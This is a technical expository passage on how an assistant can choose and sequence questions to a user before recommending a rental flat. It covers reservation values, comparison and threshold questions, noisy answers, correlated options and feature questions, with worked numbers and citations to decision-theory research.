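Persistent errors also make people look more accurate than they are. The 68% agreement between repeated judgments of chatbot responses implies 80% accuracy only if the errors were independent. If a quarter of the second answers simply repeated the first, the same agreement would imply only 69%. A builder can roughly estimate how much memory matters by repeating questions after a few minutes for some people and after several days for others. Higher agreement at the shorter interval would suggest that people are repeating their earlier answers, although some may have changed their minds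 over the longer interval.

An index rule can allow for persistent errors if every flat has a fixed series of questions. Under the theorem by Vu and colleagues, the readings for one candidate can depend on each other in any way, provided they reveal nothing about the other candidates. The assistant then has to use the correct joint probabilities for those readings. If a quarter of second answers just repeat the first, the two-question reservation value of flat 1 falls from 10.3 to 9.8, below the incumbent's value.

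### Follow-ups that bring new evidence

A follow-up is most useful when whatever caused the first error won't affect the new answer. Asking again the next day may be enough if the person was distracted. But if the listing left out the noise from the bar, the same question will probably get the same mistaken answer however long the assistant waits. The assistant should instead supply the missing information, such as a recording of the street at night, or ask whether the person could sleep above a bar that is open until midnight. It could also ask someone else who will live in the flat, since they may notice different problems.

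Better evidence can make the first question unnecessary. Suppose that after hearing a recording the person judges flat 1 correctly 90% of the time, that these errors are independent of the earlier ones, and that listening and answering costs 0.6. Asking the quick question first and playing the recording only after a favourable answer gains 0.51 after costs, compared with 0.08 for asking the quick question twice. Playing the recording straight away gains even more, 0.70, because the answer to the quick question would wrongly rule out the flat in 30% of the cases where it is good. The lift question is a better first step because its answer never rules out a flat the person would love.

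## When the person only says which option is better

So far, every answer has given the assistant some information about how good a flat is. Many people can't put a number on a flat but can easily say which of two they prefer. Such an answer is a *comparison*. If the person makes no errors, the assistant can tell from comparisons which of the flats shown so far to recommend, but it may not be able to tell whether to show another one.

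### What one comparison is worth

Suppose the incumbent is worth y, and the assistant asks whether the person would prefer a new flat of unknown value X. If they would, the assistant recommends the new flat, and otherwise it keeps the incumbent, just as it would if the person had given the new flat's exact value. The expected value of the information is therefore still E[max(X − y, 0)], provided that no flat the assistant hasn't yet asked about has an average value above y, and the reservation values of flats 1 and 2 are still 12 and 13.

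In the running example, the assistant loses nothing by learning only which option is better. Flat 1 is worth either 14 or 0, so if the person prefers it to an incumbent worth 10, it must be worth 14. The same reasoning works for flat 2, and the assistant still averages 11.4.

Knowing only which option is better may not be enough when a flat could beat the incumbent by different amounts. Suppose a third flat is equally likely to be worth 19, 11 or 0. Its reservation value is 16, so the assistant asks about it first. If the person prefers it to the incumbent, it could be worth 19 or 11, which averages 15. An assistant that knew it was worth 11 would go on to ask about flat 2 and then, if necessary, flat 1, and would gain 0.8 on average after costs. An assistant that has only the comparison stops, because it expects to gain 0.7 from asking about flat 2 and 0.75 from asking about flat 1, both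 less than the question cost of 1. The flat is worth 11 a third of the time, so the person loses 0.27 on average because the assistant doesn't know the exact value.

### The best question is also the best shortlist

The assistant can also choose which flats to compare. It could ask the person to compare one new flat with the incumbent, compare two new flats, or pick a favourite from a longer list. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) proves a surprising result about which options to offer.

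An assistant can use a set of k options in two ways. It can offer them as a shortlist, from which the person takes the option they like best. It can also use them as a question, by asking which option the person prefers, learning about their tastes from the answer, and then recommending whatever now looks best, which may be an option it didn't show. The best shortlist of k options is also a best question with k options, and it is worth the same in both uses.

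Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) give the full proof in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*. It starts from the fact that asking the person to choose from any set of options is worth at least as much as offering them that set as a shortlist, because the assistant can then always recommend the option they chose.

For any question, the assistant could list what it would recommend after each possible answer and offer that list to the person as a shortlist. The person can pick the best option on the list, whereas the question would have given them only the one that matched their answer. The shortlist is therefore worth at least as much as the question. So no question can be worth more than the best shortlist, and that shortlist is worth at least as much when the assistant uses it as a question.

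In one of their examples, half of a shop's laptop customers care only about processor speed and the other half only about battery life. Two compromise laptops have the highest average value, 0.55 each, but a customer who can choose between them gets only 0.6. Two specialized laptops average 0.525 each, but a customer who can choose between them gets 1. The two laptops with the highest averages are therefore a poor shortlist for the shop to show. All the pairs are equally good as questions, because any choice reveals which kind of customer is choosing. The best shortlist is always one of the best questions, but this example shows that some of the best questions make poor shortlists.

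The theorem assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the person are correct and that the assistant asks only one question before making a recommendation. The options' values don't have to be independent. The two flats and the incumbent worth 10 form three possible pairs, which have the following values as shortlists:

| Pair | Average value of the better one |
|---|---|
| Incumbent and flat 1 | 12 |
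| Incumbent and flat 2 | 11.6 |
| Flat 1 and flat 2 | 9.2 |

The best single comparison is between the incumbent and flat 1. An assistant that always asks the best single question therefore starts with the wrong flat, as does one that always picks the largest one-step gain.

The best pair doesn't always include the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent is worth 0.5 and new flats are equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The better of two new flats averages 0.667, while the better of one new flat and the incumbent averages 0.625, but the person has to read two new listings instead of one. The assistant can also add the incumbent as a third option, with almost no extra reading because the person already knows it. This raises the average to 0.708, provided that the third option doesn't change how the person sees the other two.

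Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, similarly distinguish the cost of producing a candidate from the cost of comparing it. For example, someone searching for the best avocado toast has to make each toast as well as taste it. When the two costs are similar, the researchers advise comparing each new candidate with an existing one. For a renter, reading a new listing corresponds to making a new toast.

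### When people choose the wrong option

Viappiani and Boutilier also allow for mistakes. If the person picks each inferior option with the same small probability, however bad it is, the theorem still holds for sets of at most k options.

People probably make more mistakes when the options are close. The *logistic model*, which for pairs is also known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person picks the worse of two options with probability

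1 / (1 + e^(γd))

where d is the difference in value and γ measures how reliably the person chooses. In this model the best shortlist may no longer be the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier prove that it falls short by at most 0.279/γ for pairs and 0.463/γ for sets of three. If the person chooses wrongly 27% of the time between flats that differ by one unit, γ is 1 and the loss for pairs is at most 0.28 units.

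The loss stays small because the person rarely picks the worse option when the two differ greatly in value, and loses little by picking it when they are close. The expected loss is largest when the options differ by 1.28/γ, where the person picks the worse one 22% of the time.

The value of a comparison is harder to calculate when answers are noisy and the candidates are related. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for the one-step value in a standard model of this kind, which researchers had thought was intractable to calculate. Choosing comparisons by this value worked well on most of their test problems, but they also describe a case where it did not.

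### Why the answers don't help the assistant stop

To see how much value can be lost when the person only compares flats, suppose the assistant has an unlimited supply of them, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each flat shown takes 0.02 off the value the person ends up with, and the person has no flat to start with.

With cardinal answers, the reservation value solves (1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so z is 0.8. The assistant stops at the first flat worth at least 0.8. It shows five flats on average, and the one it recommends averages 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 for the five flats leaves the person with 0.8 on average.

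With comparisons alone, the assistant always knows which flat is best so far but never how good it is. Suppose the person has seen two flats. If they prefer the second, the incumbent is the better of two flats. If they prefer the first, the incumbent is still the better of two flats. Either way it averages ⅔, so the answer doesn't affect the decision to stop. After k flats, the best averages k/(k + 1), whatever the answers were, and one more flat raises this average by

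1 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

| Flats shown | Average value of the best | Gain from showing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.014 |

The gain drops below 0.02 after the sixth flat, so the assistant shows everyone six flats and nets 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737 on average. In 67% of cases, the person has seen a flat worth at least 0.8 before the sixth one. In another 26%, none of the six is that good, so the assistant stops too early.

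Economists call this *fixed-sample search*. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, analysed a buyer who asks several sellers for their prices and buys from the cheapest. If prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest of n prices averages 1/(n + 1), which is the same formula with low prices in place of high values. The buyer should ask more sellers until the expected saving from one more equals the cost of asking. Stigler (1984) noted that most later economists preferred sequential analysis, in which the buyer decides after each price whether to go on. The buyer can do this because they see the prices. An assistant that hears only comparisons has to use a fixed sample here, because the answers give it no reason to stop sooner or later.

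The answers would matter if the assistant couldn't go back to an earlier flat. *A rank-based selection with cardinal payoffs and a cost of choice* (Szajowski, 2008) studies a searcher who sees only how each candidate ranks among those so far, and must take a candidate when it appears or lose it. The values are again uniform between 0 and 1, and the searcher pays a cost. When a candidate ranks high, the searcher has a chance to stop that won't return. A renter may face this problem in a city where flats are rented within hours.

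### Threshold questions

A *threshold question* asks whether a candidate is at least as good as a stated level. In the uniform example, the assistant can ask whether each flat is worth at least 0.8 and stop at the first yes. It then stops at the same flat as it would with cardinal answers, so it nets the full 0.8. When all the candidates are alike and the supply is unlimited, Pandora's rule depends only on whether a flat's value is above or below the reservation value.

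The builder should go back to comparisons only if threshold questions are more than about 70% more burdensome. If the burden of each threshold question were 0.0345 instead of 0.02, the best threshold would be lower and the net result would be 0.737, the same as with comparisons.

If the supply is limited, the assistant also needs comparisons. With only ten flats, there is an 11% chance that none reaches 0.8, and the assistant then has to know which is best. With only yes-or-no answers, it has to pick at random from the ten that failed, and it nets an average of 0.757 across all searches. If the person also says which flat they like best so far, the average is 0.792, the same as with cardinal answers.

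Candidates with different reservation values can require several thresholds. Suppose three flats each cost 0.02 to show. Flat A is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, flat B from 0 to 0.9, and flat C from 0 to 0.8. Their reservation values are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62. After showing A, the assistant should stop if A is worth at least 0.71, and otherwise show B. After showing B, it should stop if the better of the two is worth at least 0.62.

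Now suppose A is worth 0.65 and B is worse. The assistant asked whether A reached 0.71, and the person said no. That answer doesn't tell the assistant whether A reaches 0.62, so it must ask about A again or risk showing C unnecessarily. It could instead have offered three answers at the start: "at least 0.71", "between 0.62 and 0.71" and "below 0.62". A longer list of different candidates needs more levels, and with enough levels the person is in effect giving a cardinal answer.

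The assistant may need several thresholds, even for identical candidates, if it can test each candidate only once and can't ask for comparisons. Hoefer and Schewior (2023), in *Threshold Testing and Semi-Online Prophet Inequalities*, study this case for a fixed number of candidates. Tests are free, so the searcher tests every candidate and then picks the one that looks best. The results below are for long lists and compare the chosen candidate with the best one on the list.

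| How the searcher sets thresholds | Guaranteed share of the best candidate's average value |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 63% |
| Best thresholds fixed in advance | 74.5% |
| Thresholds that rise after each yes | 86.9% |

The rising thresholds start at a level that about two candidates on the list would reach. With a hundred candidates, that is roughly the top 2%. The searcher raises the threshold to the top 0.5% after the first yes, and to about the top 0.06% after the second. The low threshold secures a decent fallback, and the higher ones help tell the good candidates apart. Hoefer and Schewior also show that if the searcher can retest some candidates without increasing the total number of tests, the share approaches 100% as the list grows. An assistant can do this by asking a follow-up question about the few flats that passed.

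Errors can remove the advantage of threshold questions. If the person gives the wrong answer 4% of the time, regardless of how good the flat is, the assistant nets only about 0.74, roughly what it would with error-free comparisons. Most flats are below the threshold, so even rare mistaken yeses often end the search with a mediocre flat. Errors near the threshold do much less harm. If the person's idea of 0.8 is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 each time, the assistant nets 0.775. A quick check after each yes would therefore mainly help catch careless answers.

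### How to ask about a level

People don't think of a flat as being worth 0.8, so the assistant has to express the threshold in other terms. It can ask whether the new flat is at least as good as one the person already knows, such as the one they nearly rented last year, but this works only if the assistant knows roughly what that flat was worth to them. It can also use money, by asking whether they would still prefer the new flat to the incumbent if the new flat's rent were £60 a month higher.

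A third way is to ask whether the person would take the flat. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues studied surveys in which people first choose their favourite of several products and then say whether they would buy it. Respondents applied their budget only to the second question. An assistant that asks only which flat the person prefers may therefore settle on one they wouldn't pay for.

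The assistant can ask both questions in one message. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) note in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that a choice question can include a "none of the above" option. If the person takes this to mean "none of these is good enough to stop looking", the one question serves as both a comparison and a threshold question.

It also helps to let people say that two flats are about equally good. Erarslan and colleagues include such answers in their model. When people couldn't tell 10–20% of the pairs apart, this method clearly outperformed ones that forced a choice.

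### "Take this or see another?"

The most natural threshold question is "Would you take this one, or see another?" The person then sets the threshold by comparing the flat with what they expect from the next ones and with the trouble of looking. Viappiani and Boutilier suggest that their theorem lets users decide when to stop, since the options on the screen are both the best shortlist to offer and the best question to ask. But the theorem doesn't show that users will stop at the right time.

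The person knows how much they like the flat and how tired they are of looking, but not what the assistant still has to show them. In the uniform example, they will settle too soon if they underestimate the remaining flats and keep looking too long if they overestimate them.

| Level at which the person takes a flat | Flats seen on average | Average value of the flat taken | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
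| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

Any level between about 0.57 and 0.91 gives a better result than showing six flats and asking only for comparisons. So the person can misjudge the remaining flats by quite a lot before the builder should take the decision away from them. Very high standards do more damage than low ones because the search keeps getting longer. An assistant that uses this question should limit how many flats it shows before it suggests choosing from those.

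The assistant can also tell the person how many suitable flats remain, how their rents compare with this one's, and what the most promising one offers. If flat 2 is next, "Take this, or see one with a roof terrace and five flights of stairs?" is a better question than "Take this or see another?" If the remaining flats are much worse than those seen so far, the assistant should say so, because the person would otherwise expect similar flats to follow.

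*Secretary Problems with Interactive Ordinal Queries* (2026) considers a searcher who sees only rankings and can find out which unseen candidates would beat a threshold taken from an earlier sample. If the candidates may arrive in the worst possible order, learning which ones beat the threshold gives no better guarantee than learning how many do.

### Why comparisons can't set the scale

In the uniform example, the assistant already knew the range of values in units of the question cost. It could not have learned this range from comparisons between flats. If every flat were worth ten times as much, the person would still prefer the same flats, but the right number to show would change.

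| Range of values | Cost of showing a flat | Flats to show with comparisons alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 6 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.02 | 21 |

The person would give the same answers in all three cases, so the assistant could not tell which case it was in from any amount of comparison data.

A person's errors can show how large the differences in value between options are, but only relative to one another. In the logistic model, a person who prefers flat A to flat B 73% of the time values A more by 1/γ, and one who prefers it 95% of the time values it more by about 3/γ. The formula depends only on the product of γ and the difference, so if every difference doubles and γ halves, the model predicts exactly the same answers. The frequencies therefore measure value in units of the person's own inconsistency, and there is no fixed rate for converting those units into the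 person's time.

Erarslan and colleagues deal with this by setting the size of the errors to a constant. Their method found good candidates about equally well when they varied the constant from a quarter of its usual value to four times it. The choice would matter for deciding when to stop, because a gain in units set by that constant can't be compared with minutes or pounds.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a related argument about training language models on human preferences. They prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would like best, because such a method can't weigh a large improvement on one prompt against small improvements on others. They also object to inferring strength of preference from the Bradley–Terry model. Nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone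 would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would treat these two improvements as equally important. Also, most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so they don't show how often a person would choose each option.

Their remedy is to ask how much the person would pay for the better response. Five people gave more than 25,000 such answers and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. Nobody actually paid, so the stated amounts may be too high or too low. Still, the extra time is small compared with what the scale is worth in the uniform example. If a threshold question stated in money cost 10% more than a comparison, the assistant would net 0.79, compared with 0.737.

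An assistant can also get the scale from comparisons that include the cost. It can ask "Would you rather take this flat now, or look at three more and then choose the best?" or, for one flat at a time, "Take this or see another?" The answers show whether the person thinks a better flat is worth the trouble of finding it. If they often choose to see another after the assistant would have stopped, the assistant is probably overestimating the question cost or underestimating how much the choice matters to them, unless they are too hopeful about the flats they haven't seen.

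### Stopping rules in recent work

Recent methods that learn from comparisons mostly avoid the problem of scale. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes one that stops after a preset number of rounds. The method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) stops when the set of preferences consistent with the answers is small enough. Neither rule considers whether the next answer would improve the choice enough to justify asking, so the person may keep answering questions when the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect which option is best. Vendrov and colleagues propose avoiding this by using the expected value of information to decide when to stop, but the builder then has to supply the scale.

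In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) apply Pandora's rule to a language model that writes several responses to the same prompt. A reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The usual method generates a fixed number of responses, much as Stigler's buyer asks a fixed number of sellers. Kalayci and colleagues want to stop generating once a response is good enough, but the same score can be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

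The benchmark is the score that only one response in a hundred would beat. Any response that reaches it counts as certain to satisfy the user. For a lower score, the chance that the user accepts the response is twice the Bradley–Terry probability that the user prefers it to a response at the benchmark. A response one point below the benchmark therefore has a 54% chance. An accepted response is worth 1, and the builder states the cost of writing a response as a fraction of that value. Instead of stating a cost, the builder can set a target, such as a 90% chance of acceptance.

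With such targets, the program matched the quality of a fixed number of responses while writing 15–35% fewer. The saving is larger in the uniform example, where an assistant with a threshold question needs to show only 3.5 flats on average, or 42% fewer, to match the average quality of the best of six. But the acceptance formula is an assumption about users, and Kalayci and colleagues tested it with reward models instead of people. If an assistant can ask "Would you take this one?", the person's answer is better evidence than the formula.

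In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) use a richer comparison, in which people say how many times better one option is than another. With 15 options, comparing every pair would take 105 judgments. Their method updates the ranking after each answer, then asks for a comparison between the current leader and the highest-ranked option it hasn't been compared with. It stops when the leader is probably within a chosen percentage of the best option.

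In simulations with a tolerance of 5%, this rule saved 11–36% of the comparisons the method would otherwise have made after its starting set. When the rule ended the questions, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of runs, just under the 10% the researchers had allowed. The rule needs only ratios because a percentage loss doesn't depend on the unit, but you can't tell from ratios whether 5% is the right tolerance. On a flat worth £1,200 a month to the renter, a 5% loss comes to £720 over a year and would justify many more questions, while on a £10 lunch it comes to 50p.

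## When an answer about one candidate says something about others

People often reject a flat for a reason that applies to other flats too. Someone who turns down flat 1 because of the bar will probably turn down other flats on noisy streets, and someone who asks where they could park has given the assistant information relevant to every listing. In Weitzman's model, opening one box reveals nothing about the rest. He warned that without this assumption, the searcher would also learn about unopened boxes. He thought she should then prefer, other things being equal, a box whose reward is highly correlated with the others, because opening it adds a "positive informational externality". But he thought it would be difficult to turn this into a simple rule except in the most elementary cases.

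### A question that pays off through another flat

Suppose the incumbent is worth 10 and the assistant has two flats left to consider, both in the same building. The person is equally likely to like or dislike the building. Flat B is worth 14 if they like it and 0 if they don't. They must view Flat B before taking it, at a cost of 3, so its reservation value z, which solves ½ × (14 − z) = 3, is 8. Flat A is much smaller. It is worth 9 if they like the building and 3 if they don't, and a quick question about it costs 0.2, so its reservation value is 8.6.

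Both values are below 10, so an assistant following Pandora's rule stops. The person will never rent flat A, but their answer about it would reveal whether they like the building, and therefore what flat B is worth to them. If they don't like it, the assistant keeps the incumbent. If they do, it arranges a viewing of flat B, and the person ends up with 14 − 3 = 11. Asking about flat A first therefore gains ½ × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average.

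Weitzman's proof that the assistant should stop assumes that an answer about one option doesn't change the reservation values of the others, but here a good answer about flat A raises flat B's reservation value from 8 to 11.

An assistant using the one-step test would also stop, because the answer about flat A doesn't improve the recommendation until the person has viewed flat B. If the person were willing to take flat B without a viewing, the assistant could recommend it as soon as it knew that they liked the building. The question about flat A would then have an expected value of information of 2, and the assistant would ask it under the one-step test.

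### Recomputing reservation values after each answer

A common fix is to update the assistant's estimates for all the remaining flats after each answer, recompute their reservation values and then apply Pandora's rule as usual. Scully and Terenin discuss this kind of approach for finding good settings in expensive experiments, where similar settings tend to give similar results. It is no longer optimal there, but it performs well in practice.

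Suppose the assistant has ten flats without parking, and there is an 80% chance that the person can do without a parking space. If they can, each flat is equally likely to be worth 14 or 0 to them, independently of the others. If they can't, all ten are worth 0. The incumbent is worth 10 and each question costs 1.

At first, each flat has a 40% chance of being worth 14 and a reservation value of 11.5. If the person rejects the first flat, the chance that they can do without parking falls to two in three, and the other flats' reservation values fall to 11. After a second rejection, those values fall to 10, so the assistant can stop. This policy gains 0.8 on average over keeping the incumbent. An assistant that never updated its estimates would keep asking about flats, up to all ten, and lose 0.4 on average, because a person who needs parking would have to reject every flat.

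Recomputing uses what the assistant has learned from past answers, but ignores what the next answer will reveal about other flats. It doesn't help with flats A and B, because the assistant stops before it gets any answers. It can also leave the questions in the wrong order. Suppose everyone who would love flat 2, with its five flights of stairs, is easy-going enough to like flat 1 too. Taken separately, each flat has the same chances as before, so the reservation values are still 12 and 13 and the assistant starts with flat 2.

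| What the person would think | Probability | Flat 1 first | Flat 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flats are good | 0.2 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 18 − 1 = 17 |
| Only flat 1 is good | 0.3 | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 − 2 = 12 |
| Neither is good | 0.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Average | | 11.3 | 11.0 |

Starting with flat 1 is better because the assistant also learns a lot about flat 2 from the answer. If the person dislikes flat 1, they would certainly dislike flat 2, and the assistant can stop. If they like flat 1, the chance that they would love flat 2 doubles to two in five and flat 2's reservation value rises to 15.5, so the assistant should ask about it too.

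A builder can correct both failures by having the assistant look one question further ahead. For each question it could ask now, the assistant calculates the average result of asking it and then following the recomputed rule, and it chooses the question with the best average. This technique, called *rollout*, gains the extra 0.3 in both examples. If the calculations are exact, it never does worse on average than the recomputed rule alone. It can still miss a plan whose benefit comes only after two preparatory questions.

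### Guarantees for correlated boxes

Computer scientists have studied how close a fast method can come to the best plan when boxes are correlated. Most of their results apply to minimizing a total cost, such as the price of a repair plus the cost of getting quotes.

The results use three benchmarks. In a *fully adaptive* plan, the answers determine both which box to open next and when to stop. In a *partially adaptive* plan, the order is fixed in advance and the answers determine only when to stop. In a *non-adaptive* plan, the assistant opens a fixed set of boxes and takes the one containing the lowest value.

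*Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) then proved better ones for recomputing reservation values, both when the update uses the exact price in each opened box and when it uses only the fact that the price wasn't low enough to stop. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) lowered the approximation factor further with a different method. The method solves a linear program to get a rough timetable for the boxes, opens them in a random order based on that timetable, and stops when a measure of the search effort reaches half the lowest price found.

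| Method | Benchmark | Expected total cost is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues (2019) | Best non-adaptive plan | 1.58 times |
| Chawla and colleagues (2019) | Best partially adaptive plan | 9.22 times |
| Gergatsouli and Tzamos, exact updates | Best partially adaptive plan | 5.828 times |
| Gergatsouli and Tzamos, partial updates | Best partially adaptive plan | 4.428 times |
| Bansal and colleagues | Best partially adaptive plan | 4 times |

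No fast method can guarantee a factor below 4 unless P = NP, even if it is fully adaptive. The version that uses less of each answer has the better guarantee, but both figures are upper limits, so it may not do better in practice. It does need less data, because the number of past cases it requires grows only polynomially with the number of boxes, whereas nobody can learn the exact version from samples.

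A fixed order can be a severe restriction. *Optimization with Costly Information* (Chawla, 2026) gives an example in which the first box is useless itself but reveals which other box is good. With twenty other boxes, a fully adaptive plan opens two, while a fixed order can't use the clue and opens about ten on average.

*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) guarantees a result within a certain factor of the best fully adaptive plan. That factor grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of scenarios, where a scenario is one complete list of what all the boxes contain. Whether a fast method can achieve a constant factor is an open question. The paper shows that this question is essentially the same as one about the *uniform decision tree*, a long-studied problem of using as few tests as possible to find out which of several equally likely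 hypotheses is true.

None of these factors carries over to an assistant that maximizes the value of the final choice minus the question costs. For that objective, Chawla and colleagues (2019) proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any constant share of what even the best non-adaptive plan achieves. This version is hard because the net gain can be a small difference between two large amounts. In the example of flats A and B, the best plan improves the final choice by 2 on average and spends 1.7 on the question and the viewing. A plan that led to the same choices at 20% higher cost would leave the person worse off than if the assistant had stopped. Chawla lists this version as an open problem and suggests looking for assumptions that make it easier, such as correlation only between boxes that are close together.

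Some kinds of correlation allow an exact solution. *Nested search* (2026) studies correlation with a tree structure, as when flats share a street and streets share a neighbourhood. This search problem is a special case of the branching bandit, and Weiss proved in 1988 that a rule with one number per option is optimal for branching bandits. Flats A and B fit this pattern if the assistant must ask about flat A before it can arrange a viewing of flat B. After a good answer about flat A, flat B's reservation value is 11. The value z for the question about flat A then solves ½ × (11 − z) = 0.2, which gives z = 10.6. The assistant asks because this is above 10.

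*Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) combines constraints on the order in which boxes are opened with structured correlation, and shows how to compute the best fully adaptive plan in polynomial time. *When and Where To Submit A Paper* (2024) finds a simple optimal index for one form of correlation shared by all the boxes.

### Questions that open no box

Flat A was useful only for what it revealed about flat B, so the assistant could just as well have asked whether the person likes the building. That question, like "Do you need parking?", is a *feature question*. It has no reservation value in Weitzman's sense because it doesn't correspond to any flat the person could take.

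The expected value of information applies to questions about features as well as questions about a particular candidate, such as a flat, because it depends only on how much the answers would improve the best recommendation.

Suppose the person is equally likely to need parking or not, and the incumbent is worth 10. Flat 3 has a garage and a higher rent, so it is worth 14 to someone who needs parking and 8 to someone who doesn't. Flat 4 has no parking and is worth 4 to someone who needs it and 13 to someone who doesn't. The assistant may recommend either flat without asking. The best recommendation now is flat 3, which is worth 11 on average. If the assistant knew whether the person needed parking, it could recommend a flat worth 14 or 13, which averages 13.5, so the parking question is worth 13.5 − 11 = 2.5.

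Asking how good flat 3 would be is also worth 2.5, because the answer reveals whether the person needs parking. An assistant that used the answer only to judge flat 3 would value the question at 1, since after a bad answer it would fall back on the incumbent instead of recommending flat 4. The two questions are equally informative here, but the parking question is easier to answer because the person doesn't have to read a listing. If the effort of answering subtracts 0.3 from the value of the parking question and 1 from the value of the question about flat 3, the parking question is better by 0.7.

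For a short list, the computation is quick. The assistant can draw 1,000 possible taste profiles from its beliefs. For each possible answer, it weights every profile by how likely a person with those tastes would be to give that answer, averages each flat's value across the profiles and picks the flat with the highest average. With twenty flats and a yes-or-no question, it adds up about 40,000 weighted values, so a computer can compare a hundred questions almost instantly.

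The computation gets slow when the assistant searches a large catalogue for the best options to compare. Vendrov and colleagues used 1,682 films, which form about 1.4 million possible pairs, and 943 taste profiles. Checking every pair took more than a day, while their method took one to three seconds. It treats the films' attributes as continuously adjustable, improves them step by step, and then replaces the resulting imaginary films with real ones.

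Vendrov and colleagues also let the assistant ask the person to compare features, such as whether they would prefer a comedy or a drama. People can often answer this more easily than a question about two films they haven't seen. The method assumes that they answer as if everything else were equal. A renter who has to choose between "larger" and "more central" may instead assume that the central flat costs more, and the assistant would misread the answer.

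### When a feature question beats a question about a flat

The number of flats that share the feature matters most. In the earlier example of flats without parking, suppose the assistant can ask, at a cost of 0.3, whether the person needs parking. The table shows the average gain over the incumbent. In the middle column, the assistant recomputes its reservation values after each answer.

| Flats without parking | Ask only about flats | Ask about parking first |
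|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

If there is only one flat, the assistant should ask about it directly, because the answer settles both whether the person can do without parking and whether they like the flat. Asking about parking when there are more flats can save the person from rejecting several of them. If the person can do without parking, the assistant can also keep looking after two rejections, because the answer has ruled out parking as the reason.

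A feature question is less useful when the assistant can already guess the answer. If there were a 95% chance that the person could do without parking, asking about parking first would gain 1.60 with ten flats, and asking only about flats would gain 1.59. A feature question is also less useful when the person's answer is unreliable. People know whether they own a car, but they may misjudge whether they could live with an open-plan kitchen, and showing them a photograph of a real one may get a better answer.

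Under the one-step test, the assistant would never ask the parking question in this example. Even if the person can do without parking, each flat is worth only 7 on average, so the assistant would still recommend the incumbent. The question's expected value of information is therefore zero, although the plan that starts with it gains up to 1.3. Feature questions often narrow the list without settling the choice, so a builder who includes them should value them by rollout.

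The simulations by Vendrov and colleagues show a similar weakness when the assistant compares whole films. Choosing the pair with the highest one-step value each time gave the best recommendations after two questions, but it took six questions to cut the average loss from a wrong recommendation by about 90%. A shortcut that drew two taste profiles at random and compared their favourite films took five.

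### Users who belong to a few taste types

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse how many feature questions an assistant should ask when tastes come in types. A user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two types. By default, one type wants "no" on every feature and the other wants "yes", but each preference departs from the default with probability p, which is below ½. The assistant asks about k features, guesses the rest and produces something to match, such as a holiday itinerary. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

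n − k − B

One question therefore carries the same penalty as one wrong guess. After hearing the answers, the assistant does best by guessing the more likely type's default for every remaining feature.

Suppose the two types are equally common. Without a question, half the guesses are wrong on average. After one answer, each remaining guess is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). One question is therefore better than none when

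(n − 1)(1 − 2p)² > 1

With ten features, this holds if p is below 1/3, and with three features only if p is below about 0.15. A second question is never worth adding on its own, because its answer either matches the first or produces a tie, and neither gives the assistant a reason to change its guess.

If one type of user is much more common, the assistant may do best on average by asking nothing, but this is very bad for users of the other type. The table shows average utilities when 90% of users are the majority type and p is 0.02.

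| Features | Questions | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 0 | 29.4 | 0.6 | 26.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 |

With six features, the question lowers average utility by 0.5 but raises the minority's utility from almost nothing to 4.8. An assistant that maximizes the average wouldn't ask it, so Park and colleagues also consider objectives that give more weight to the users who do worst. As this weight increases, the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually falls. Extra questions can't protect the very worst-off users in this model, because however many the assistant asks, some rare user will want the opposite of every remaining guess.

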